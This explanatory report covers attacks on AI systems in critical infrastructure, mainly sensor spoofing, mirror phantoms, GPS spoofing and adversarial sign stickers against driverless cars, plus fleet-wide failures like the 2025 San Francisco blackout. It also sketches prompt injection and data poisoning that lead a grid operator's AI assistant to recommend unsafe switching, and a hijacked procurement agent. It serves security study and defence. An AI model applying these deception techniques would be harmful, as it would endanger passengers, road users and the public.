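# Cyberattacks on autonomous AI systems in critical infrastructure

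## Why would anyone attack the AI that runs infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications, whose failure would seriously harm the public. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in many of them, such as driving vehicles, planning freight, advising power-plant engineers and answering the public's questions. An attacker who controls or misleads one of these AI systems may be able to cause physical or political harm without direct access to the machinery behind it. Whether an attack is worth the effort depends on where the AI is used, what it can do without a person's approval and how many copies of it are running.

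According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the usual American definition dates from 2001, when Congress singled out systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The White House's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), a presidential memorandum, uses almost the same wording. The definition proved hard to apply. A federal list grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Officials have since shifted emphasis from individual sites toward functions, such as keeping electricity flowing. This approach also suits AI better. If ten ports rent the same scheduling model from one supplier, they all depend on it, but it would probably not appear on any list of dams and power stations.

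Utilities and factories use two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, billing and records, while operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment, which includes opening valves, controlling turbines and shutting machines down when something goes wrong. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that restarting a plant's controller often disrupts production, so engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead and test each update thoroughly first. OT equipment also tends to stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines. A known flaw can therefore remain unpatched in a plant long after an office would have fixed it. OT was once isolated from outside networks, but it increasingly shares networks and operating systems with IT, so an intruder can sometimes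 get from one to the other.

### Where AI sits today

Engineers describe the distance between machinery and office with the Purdue model, a stack of levels numbered from 0 to 5. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used it to map established and possible uses of AI in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025):

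| Level | What sits there | An example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Sensor readings supply the training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A compact model inside the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and software for one process or line | A model spots early signs of a fault and alerts the operator |
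| 3: site-wide supervision | Production systems and archives of plant data | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and agents speed up business processes |

In this picture, the AI at levels 0 to 3 is typically a predictive model, trained on past readings, that outputs a number or a warning. Large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, are typically used only at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data that staff have exported from the plant.

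In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed reports on AI use in US finance, water and energy and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). Two years later, *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) described one at two gas power plants. The assistant helps engineers work out which conditions could have triggered an emergency shutdown. Doing this by hand can take a senior engineer hours, because it requires tracing signals backward through thousands of linked blocks of control logic. At one site, the assistant's map of that logic has 221,000 nodes across seven controllers. Ordinary fixed software does the tracing, while a language model running on the site's own hardware interprets unclear questions and puts the results into words. The assistant has read-only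 access and cannot change anything in the plant, though its explanations can still be wrong.

At level 1, AI has begun to control equipment directly. The Japanese manufacturer Yokogawa released a version of its CENTUM plant-control system on November 19, 2026 with learned control as a standard function, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and published without a human reading it first. The model runs in the controller and computes the commands to the equipment while an operator watches on the usual screen. In early 2022, Yokogawa's AI ran two valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The plant later adopted it, using 40% less steam than under manual control to hold the liquid at its level. The test was narrow, but Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM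 systems since 1975, and a standard function can spread through that customer base more easily than a one-off project.

Today's industrial AI works within limits set by the underlying control system, but *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) proposes that AI agents build and revise the control system itself.

Vehicles fit the Purdue model less neatly. A driverless car carries its own sensors, controllers and planning software, so the lower levels are in one machine. The company's servers and staff are somewhere in the levels above.

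### From advising to acting alone

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as databases, software and control interfaces. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national security agencies describe a typical agent as a language model with tools, outside data sources, a memory and a procedure for planning. The tools let an agent do things that a chatbot leaves to a person. For example, a chatbot can only draft a bad email, while an agent with access to the mail server can also send it.

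Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each action. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision separate from capability. A simple program that runs unattended all day has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions that an agent's tools allow. Their example is an agent that needs no supervision because all it can do is use a calculator.

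Engineers have ranked automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are a well-known later example. Feng and colleagues use five levels. Three are enough for judging an attack.

At the lowest level of autonomy, the system advises and a person acts, as at the two gas plants. At the next level, the system prepares an action and a person approves it. Some systems need approval for every action. Others, which Feng and colleagues place just below full autonomy, request approval only in risky situations that someone specified beforehand, so an attacker will look for a harmful action that nobody thought to list. At the highest level, the system acts alone, and people can at most watch and step in. Yokogawa's learned control works this way,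 as does a driverless car for most of its journey. Such cars may still have remote assistance, meaning staff at a distance who answer the vehicle's queries when its software is uncertain.

A system's official level of autonomy can differ from its level in practice. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) sketch a scenario at an electricity-grid operator in *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure. An attacker tampers with a source that the operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible, and a tired employee, short of time, accepts it. The weak point is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. If staff approve everything, a system that officially only advises is effectively autonomous, with a short delay for approval.

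### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

An attack on AI targets an AI system or one of its suppliers, while an attack with AI uses AI as a tool against any target. A criminal who steals a water utility's passwords with a convincing email written by a language model has attacked with AI. If the criminal hides instructions in a document to make the utility's AI assistant mislead its staff, that is an attack on AI. An operation can be both, since an attacker can use a language model to write the hidden instructions.

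Crichton and colleagues instead divide the risk into malicious use of AI and "vulnerabilities or failures" in deployed systems, a category that combines attacks and accidents. Separating the two helps in judging evidence. If a self-driving car misreads a foggy road on its own, the accident is weak evidence that anyone could cause it at will. Similarly, a rise in AI-assisted break-ins doesn't measure how often anyone attacks AI, especially since capable groups were already attacking infrastructure without using AI.

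Attacks on AI have a vocabulary of their own:

- An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it.
- *Sensor spoofing* means feeding false signals to a sensor such as a camera, laser scanner or satellite receiver.
- *Prompt injection* means placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction.
- *Data poisoning* means corrupting the data from which a model learns or which it looks up.
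- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model or program that a chosen trigger sets off.
- A *supply-chain attack* reaches an AI system through something it depends on. The *AI supply chain* includes data, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), software packages, add-ons and cloud services.
- A *transfer attack* works on one model although the attacker built it against another, sometimes a home-made imitation of the real target.

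On the defending side, *robustness* is a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are unusual or manipulated. *Bounded deployment* means limiting an AI system's authority, connections and possible damage by design, on the assumption that robustness will sometimes fail.

### The attacker's arithmetic

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is an investment. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value one by multiplying the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracting the cost of finding the weakness and preparing the attack. They add that failed attempts reduce the value in proportion: if one attempt in ten fails, the attacker loses a tenth of the takings. With that factor written in, the sum is:

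*expected gain = chance of success × copies reached × gain per copy − cost*

Suppose an attack on driverless vehicles costs 500,000 dollars to prepare, brings in 1,000 dollars per vehicle and succeeds one time in five. The expected return from attacking one vehicle is 200 dollars, so the attacker loses nearly the whole investment. If the attack targets a fleet of 4,000 vehicles running the same software, the expected return is 0.2 × 4,000 × 1,000, or 800,000 dollars, for a profit of 300,000 dollars. The attack breaks even at 2,500 vehicles. Now suppose the company has people check unusual actions, and these checks stop nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. The chance of success drops to one in fifty and the expected return to 80,000 dollars, so the attacker can expect to lose 420,000 dollars.

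Because the vehicles are identical, the attack may well work on all of them or on none. The company would then face a one-in-five chance of losing control of its whole fleet at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail simultaneously because they share a component. If the attack instead worked or failed separately on each vehicle, it would hit about 800 of them, and very rarely fewer than 700 or more than 900. The expected yield is 800,000 dollars in both cases, so this average doesn't show the company's risk of losing the whole fleet.

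Autonomy mainly raises an attack's chance of success. An attacker must also fool each person who has to approve an action, and in the invented case, removing those people multiplies the yield by ten. CISA recommends keeping people involved in the active control of OT, partly for safety reasons. The system's permissions separately determine the gain per copy. A hijacked agent that can pay invoices is worth more to an attacker than one that can only read them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce.

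Reliance on the AI also increases what an attacker gains from each copy. A freight company that has let its human planners go is in a much weaker position to refuse a ransom than one that can go back to them for a week. CISA's guidance warns that this dependence can also develop gradually, as staff who lean on AI lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Reliance can also make an attack more likely to succeed, because people who have stopped checking the AI's work catch fewer problems.

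When many systems run identical copies of an AI, an attacker can reach more of them at little extra cost. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a working attack on an application with 10,000 users probably costs less than one on an application with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less. Thapa and colleagues see the same effect further up the supply chain, where one compromised model, software library or update channel may reach many otherwise unconnected organisations. However, the makers of popular products usually defend them better, which raises the cost of an attack and lowers its chance of success, so a large fleet is a tempting target only if its security has not kept pace with its size.

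Using AI in an attack changes the cost more than any other term. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to make it profitable to attack software that had been too obscure to be worth the effort. If the cost in the invented example falls from 500,000 dollars to 50,000, a fleet of 250 unchecked vehicles is enough to break even. A defence can also stop being good enough simply because attacks get cheaper. The company's human checks still reduce the yield to 80,000 dollars, but that now exceeds the cost, so the attack is profitable again.

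### What the sum leaves out

A criminal has little reason to spend months learning to fool a model if a stolen password opens the same valve. AI is an attractive target when it offers something an ordinary break-in doesn't, as a trusted agent can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with wide access to a company's finances. An intruder who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains that access and can approve payments, and the logs look normal because the agent is allowed to approve them.

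Many attackers aren't after money. Carlini and colleagues set aside curiosity, ideology, spying and national security to concentrate on crime. A state that wants to black out a city doesn't need thousands of identical targets. If an attack costs 500,000 dollars and has a one-in-five chance of success, a single target is worth attacking when success is worth more than 2.5 million dollars to the attacker, and a government might value control of one power station far above that. The difficulty for a saboteur is choosing the right target. The Congressional Research Service notes that Allied planners in the Second World War struggled to work out which factories in the Axis war economy were critical, and even successful bombing often achieved less than they hoped because the economy adapted.

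The attacker's gain also does not measure the public's loss. An attack that earns $1,000 per vehicle could block ambulances or injure passengers.

Finally, a company may respond to the first strange incident by stopping its vehicles or changing their software. If it does so after the attack has reached 2,000 of the 4,000 vehicles, the expected yield halves to 400,000 dollars and the attacker loses 100,000. This gives an attacker a reason to hit every copy at once, and a company a reason to be able to stop quickly. A power plant is less able to respond this way, since stopping may be the harm the attacker wanted.

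## Can a driverless vehicle be deceived through its sensors?

Researchers have fed false readings to cameras, laser scanners, radar, motion sensors and satellite receivers, nearly everything a driverless vehicle uses to find its way. Making the vehicle do something dangerous is harder, because the false reading has to pass through several stages of software, any of which may correct it. Many published attacks were tested against only one stage, so the chance of success on a real road is usually lower than the main success rate a paper reports, although a few combinations of car and attack have worked every time.

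### The path of a ghost car

A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distance by sending out a pulse of infrared light and timing the echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has made a 60-metre round trip from an object 30 metres away. The scanner repeats this measurement in many directions to build a cloud of points that traces the shapes of nearby objects. To spoof the scanner, an attacker fires a laser of the same wavelength at it and times the pulses to look like echoes. The right pattern of pulses will add points that resemble the back of a car, even though the road is empty.

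In the conventional design, this ghost car then passes through seven stages:

1. *Sensing*: the scanner records the false points along with the real ones.
2. *Perception*: a model groups the points, labels the group as a car and gives it a confidence score.
3. *Localization*: the vehicle works out its own position, which it needs in order to place the ghost on the map.
4. *Tracking*: software links detections from one frame to the next and drops objects that appear only briefly.
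5. *Prediction*: a model forecasts where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds.
6. *Planning*: the vehicle chooses a path and speed that avoid the forecast positions.
7. *Control*: the plan becomes steering, acceleration and braking.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and drew the attacks in them as error-propagation graphs. Each node is an attack, an error in one component or a physical consequence such as a collision. The links between nodes have conditions that an error must meet to pass from one to the next. The nodes also have rough grades for properties such as precision (how closely the attacker controls the error), continuity (how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame) and distance from the vehicle. For example, an error that appears in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium grade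 for continuity.

The graph for the ghost car shows two routes to hard braking. The direct one is to make a ghost appear right in front of the vehicle, where the planner brakes at once. Spoofing works worst at that range because a real car a few metres away returns a dense set of points, while an attacker can inject only a limited number of false ones within a narrow angle. Zhang and colleagues consider such spoofing difficult at under five metres against modern scanners and robust detectors.

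The attacker can instead fake a car at medium range, which takes fewer points because a real car returns fewer at that distance. The attacker moves the fake car a little in each frame, so that the tracking software assigns it a speed and direction. Suppose it appears to be coming out of a side street 30 metres ahead, and the prediction model places it in the vehicle's lane in two seconds. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle would get there at the same moment, so the planner brakes hard. Because the vehicle brakes for a predicted collision, the attacker doesn't need to fake a close object.

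This route requires the ghost to persist and move plausibly over many frames. In an earlier experiment described in the survey, sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. An attack that works on the prediction model alone could have no effect on a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Researchers had attacked a prediction model that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo may make no forecast at all for an object that is barely moving.

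Tracking can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues took recorded driving data and changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and dropped the car, along with the history needed to predict the car's movements. An attacker needs less precision to change the label than to make the car vanish from the sensor data.

The graphs show which routes are possible but not how likely they are, so the chance of success in the attacker's calculation has to come from driving tests. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. When 15 researchers in the field reviewed a sample, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how they handle uncertainty.

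### Mirrors and false satellites

An attacker can also deceive a laser scanner with a mirror instead of a laser. The scanner calculates an object's position as if light always travelled in a straight line. If a pulse hits a mirror five metres away, bounces to a wall ten metres from the mirror and returns by the same path, the scanner records an object behind the mirror, 15 metres from the scanner. A mirror can also hide whatever is behind it by deflecting the pulses toward the ground or the sky.

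Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tried both tricks outdoors. To hide an object, they stood a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror in front of a traffic cone, four metres from a parked test car. The cone vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried. The car's open-source software, Autoware, marked the space as free to drive through, although it contained both a cone and a mirror.

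To create the phantom car, the team used an array of mirror tiles that cost about 60 dollars. With two tiles, Autoware detected an unknown object. With four, it detected a car with 65% confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74%. The team then let the software drive toward the six-tile array at 8 km/h, and the car stopped for the phantom at each of three mirror angles. At 60 degrees, it stopped well before the turn. At 30 degrees, the phantom appeared suddenly when the car was only a few metres from the mirrors, and the car braked sharply.

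Close range is therefore less of an obstacle for mirrors than for false pulses, because a mirror reflects the scanner's own light and the attacker doesn't have to time anything. The tests still favoured the attacker in some ways, because the car was moving slowly in a car park in mostly clear weather and its main object detector used only laser data. A following vehicle hit the back of the braking car, but only in a simulator.

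Satellite spoofing targets a vehicle's estimate of its own position. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and an attacker can transmit imitations. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signals begin in step with the real ones, gradually overpower them and then drift out of step, shifting the position the receiver calculates. If the receiver places the vehicle one metre to the left of its lane's centre when it is actually in the middle, the vehicle will steer right to correct the error and end up one metre to the right of centre.

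Interference of this kind also affects ships, but a driverless car has more ways to check its position. It typically compares the satellite position with its motion sensors and with what its cameras or laser scanner detect of a detailed map. The false position is also often accurate only to within metres, while the car needs to know which lane it is in. One attack in the survey by Zhang and colleagues gets around these checks by exploiting moments when the other sources are less certain and the satellite signal is given more weight. A position error can also affect later stages, such as predicting what other vehicles will do. When the team shifted a vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded data, the prediction model wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate toward it.

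### Printed signs against cars on sale

A printed sign or sticker needs no equipment at the roadside and can affect every vulnerable car that passes, whereas a laser operator has to aim at one vehicle at a time. The printed pattern is an adversarial example. A sign detector is a neural network that turns an image into scores, including one for "stop sign". An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how each change of colour affects that score and adjust the sticker step by step until the score falls sharply. To make the pattern work once printed and seen by a moving camera, the attacker optimises it over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. The pattern means nothing to a human reader, unlike the written signs that some vehicle models may follow as commands.

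Light, like ink, can cause a vision system to misread a road sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier misclassified it as an 80 km/h sign. In another experiment, reflective patches that were hard to notice by day disrupted sign recognition only when headlights struck them at night.

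Carmakers keep their networks secret, so an attacker has to rely on a transfer attack, which is designed against a public detector and then used on the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They chose three published methods of hiding a sign (RP2, SIB and FTE) that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. The original code wasn't public, so the team rebuilt the methods and confirmed that they worked about as well as the originals, or better, against the detectors they were designed for.

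The team used each of the three methods with two public detectors to make stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, giving five pairings of car and sign. With three methods and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the team tested each in three drives.

The car recognised the sign on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it on every run in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

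| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The method with the best published record failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had once fooled a production car of an undisclosed model. The two successful attacks both hid stop signs from the car that recognised both stop and speed limit signs, but no sticker hid the speed limit from it. The low average success rate would do little to reassure a carmaker whose own car missed a stop sign every time. An attacker would have to find out which sticker works on which car, probably by buying or renting cars and testing them.

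Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four, and the two successes show that results can vary a lot even between signs on one car. The test also measured whether a sign appeared on the driver's display. A missing stop symbol is dangerous mainly when the driver relies on it or the car acts on the signs it recognises.

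### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

A feature that the team discovered during the tests may explain part of the gap between laboratory and road. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still reacted as if the sign were there, and stopped doing so only once they had passed its position. The team calls this *spatial memorization*. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds.

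With such a memory, a car needs to recognise a sign only once. To hide the sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake one, a single success is enough. If there are *m* such moments, the attack works on the detector with probability *p₁* at the first, *p₂* at the second and so on, and each moment is independent of the others, then:

*chance of hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ*

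*chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)*

If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments, hiding an object for all ten succeeds about 35% of the time, while faking one at least once is almost certain. If the chance is only 20%, hiding almost never works, but faking still succeeds 89% of the time.

Researchers had usually reported the average success rate over all distances, which hides this difference. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second averages 50%, but it will never hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory. When Wang and colleagues tested FTE against the detector it was built for, it worked 47.5% of the time on average but only 3.1% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. Using their version of the formula, they calculated a 5.2% chance that it would hide the sign for the whole approach.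 SIB worked 87.1% of the time on average, but its calculated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 45.1%.

The number of moments depends on speed. It equals the time the car spends within detection range of the sign, divided by the time it needs to store a sign. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, and at that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres. At 30 mph it takes just over two. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the sticker has a 90% chance of working at each moment, hiding the sign succeeds about 24% of the time at the lower speed and 79% at the higher. The slow tests may therefore have made hiding look harder than it would be on an ordinary road.

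Independence is also a strong assumption, because a sticker that fails due to the angle of the sun will probably fail again a second later. If one shared condition decided the outcome at all ten moments, hiding and faking would both succeed 90% of the time. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. Every combination in the road tests gave the same result on all three runs, which suggests that fixed conditions, such as the car's software and the light that afternoon, mattered more than chance.

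Memory can't explain the whole gap either. The stickers fooled only one car, which had memory, and none of them worked on the only car without it. The carmakers' detectors must differ in other ways, which outsiders can't inspect.

The team did not try fake signs on the four production cars, so the low success rate on those cars is evidence about hiding signs but little evidence about faking them. Their own formula implies that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. For SIB, they calculated an average success rate of 64.2% for faking a stop sign against six other research models, and 12.4% for hiding one. A driverless car that obeyed a fake stop sign would halt where following traffic doesn't expect it.

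### Cross-checking the sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, so one sensor can reveal a deception aimed at another. For example, a false object created with laser echoes doesn't appear in a camera image, and a sticker that fools a camera doesn't change the shape of the sign in a laser scan. In early fusion, software merges the raw or lightly processed data before looking for objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately, and another program reconciles the results.

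How much combining sensors helps depends on how the vehicle handles disagreements between them. Suppose an attacker can fool the laser scanner one time in five and the camera one time in five, independently. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attacker must fool both to make it brake for a false one, which happens 4% of the time. But the attacker can hide a real obstacle by fooling either sensor, and trying both works 36% of the time. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, false obstacles work 36% of the time and hiding real ones works 4% of the time. Real systems use more complex rules that weigh the sensors' confidence, but they still have to balance unnecessary stops against missed obstacles.

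Researchers have rarely tested attacks on sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues examined, only four had been tried against a system that combines sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, found a similar gap in a survey of 48 studies, of which seven attacked fusion and 15 included any real-world testing. Sixteen proposed combining sensors as a defence but gave no evidence that this would stop the attack in question. Fusion might defeat most of the single-sensor attacks in the literature, or it might fail against an attacker who prepares for it, but there are too few tests to tell.

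According to the surveys, an attacker can find situations in which a single sensor dominates the combined result and attack only that sensor, or build a physical object whose shape fools the camera and the laser scanner together. Timing is another weakness, because the software has to match data from different sensors recorded at the same instant. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the laser data by one second in a recorded scene, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle ten metres ahead.

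Khan and colleagues also propose an attack in which an infrared projector shows the camera a pedestrian while a laser or electromagnetic device adds matching points to the laser scan. They simulated the outcome by pasting a picture of a pedestrian and a cluster of points into recorded data. The model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 for a real car in the scene. This is weak evidence that the attack would work on the road, because they present only one example and don't compare it with a run containing just one of the two fakes. They also list the model, PointPillars, elsewhere as a laser-only detector, so the picture may have contributed little. A real attacker would also have to get past the camera's infrared filter and align the two fakes to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, from as far as 100 metres away.

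Defenders can add a sensor that an attack doesn't affect. Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera at their mirrors and saw a cool rectangle against the warm road. The place where the phantom car should have been was no warmer than the ground around it. However, thermal cameras have lower resolution and work less well on hot days, when everything is at a similar temperature. Some newer laser scanners vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, so that false echoes stand out. Some software checks whether an object moves plausibly and blocks the view of what is behind it, as a solid body would. These measures complement attempts to make the models themselves more robust through adversarial training or certified defences.

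### Models that drive from end to end

Some newer designs replace most of the separate stages with one neural network that turns sensor data into a path. The survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover these designs. They have no separate tracker and planner to filter out an error, but an attacker also can't rely on known weaknesses in those stages.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested an attack on models that plan a vehicle's path, using a single printed-style patch meant to work in many scenes. The tests ran on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. For one model, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases in which the planned path came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one recorded drive, the model's collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but the patch never sent it off the road or into oncoming lanes.

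*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes patches that steer a vehicle along a course the attacker chooses instead of causing a collision. On a physical test platform, the researchers showed the patches on a phone screen, and the steering followed whichever patch was active. The vehicle completed the attacker's full sequence in both test environments. In simulation, patches made with one set of models also worked on two others, with completion scores from 79% to 100% over four routes.

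These results are more informative than a detector's error rate because they measure how the vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. It cites another in which patches on the road surface made a car with a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. But neither of the new results for end-to-end models comes from a production car, so the 2024 sign tests are still the better guide to vehicles people can buy.

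All the attacks described here were experiments. Malicious attacks on road vehicles' sensors may still have happened, since both surveys collect academic papers, not incident reports. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles that companies reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but the total doesn't separate accidents from attacks. An investigator might also struggle to tell them apart, because a phantom that leaves only a cluster of points in the vehicle's log could look like an ordinary sensor fault.

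## Can one failure stop a whole fleet of driverless vehicles?

A laser or a doctored sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet (one company's driverless taxis) also depend on shared services. When one of those services fails, cars miles apart can stop together. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in the Chinese city of Wuhan in March 2026. Nobody has shown that either was an attack, and the cars did not all freeze at once in either city.

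### What the cars have in common

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in late November 2026, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Fleet figures for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, are older and less consistent. An AI-written digest attached to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) lists more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan alone as of late 2024, while in April 2026 Bloomberg reported "hundreds" across more than a dozen cities.

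The company's servers assign passengers to cars, track each car's condition and can order it to pull over. All the cars in a city typically use the same detailed map, so one wrong entry about a closed road can mislead every car that goes there. The cars receive new driving software over the mobile network, which also connects them to the company's remote assistance staff. The company normally signs each update cryptographically, and a car installs only code with a valid signature. An intruder who gained control of the signing process could put the same hostile code on every car, though a company that sends each update to a few cars first has a chance to catch it before it reaches the rest.

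Waymo's recalls show how many vehicles a fault in shared software can affect. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they could drive past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). In November, after more incidents in construction zones, California took Waymo's cars off its freeways and the company paused freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Less than two weeks later Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles, partly for entering closed freeway lanes.

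### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm its choice before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and cars sat in the road until they received a response. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

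According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing held by city supervisors, a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Other Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two cars themselves. Waymo's emergency hotline was also slow, taking almost an hour in one case.

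The summary also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which looks too high for a count of separate cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the fleet in the whole San Francisco area was only "more than 1,200" nine months later. The 1,500 may be a count of stoppages, with some cars stalling several times.

Some of the stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may therefore clear a car to drive when it still can't move, because the car in front of it is still waiting for help. The analysis suggests that remote assistance would need to treat the cars as parts of one system to get them moving.

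### How the queue gets out of hand

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company runs 800 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes one minute. The 400 requests an hour take 400 minutes of work, enough to keep about seven people busy. With 20 people on duty, the company seems well prepared.

In a blackout, each moving car starts sending six requests an hour. Answering the fleet's 4,800 requests an hour would take 80 people. The 20 on duty can answer 1,200, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour, or one more waiting car every second.

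It can't grow at that rate for long, because there are only 800 cars and a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. The queue levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as staff can answer:

*cars moving = answers per minute × minutes of driving between requests*

Staff answer 20 requests a minute and a moving car drives for ten minutes between requests, so the fleet settles at 200 cars moving and 600 stuck. Each stuck car then waits about half an hour (600 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes). About 380 cars are stopped in the road after ten minutes, and about 570 after thirty.

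According to the formula, doubling the staff to 40 would keep 400 cars moving, and so would halving the number of requests. A software update can halve requests across the fleet within days, while hiring and training 20 people takes much longer. Waymo's main remedy after the blackout was such an update, which tells cars about a regional power cut so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. The drawback is that a person checks fewer of the cars' decisions.

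The invented company has one assistant for every 40 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports a similar real ratio for February 2026, with about 70 people on duty for 3,000 vehicles. But outsiders can't calculate how large a surge those 70 could handle, because they don't know how often the cars send requests for help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office investigated seven American driverless-vehicle companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to give that figure. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to disclose its staffing ratio or say when it would have more capacity.

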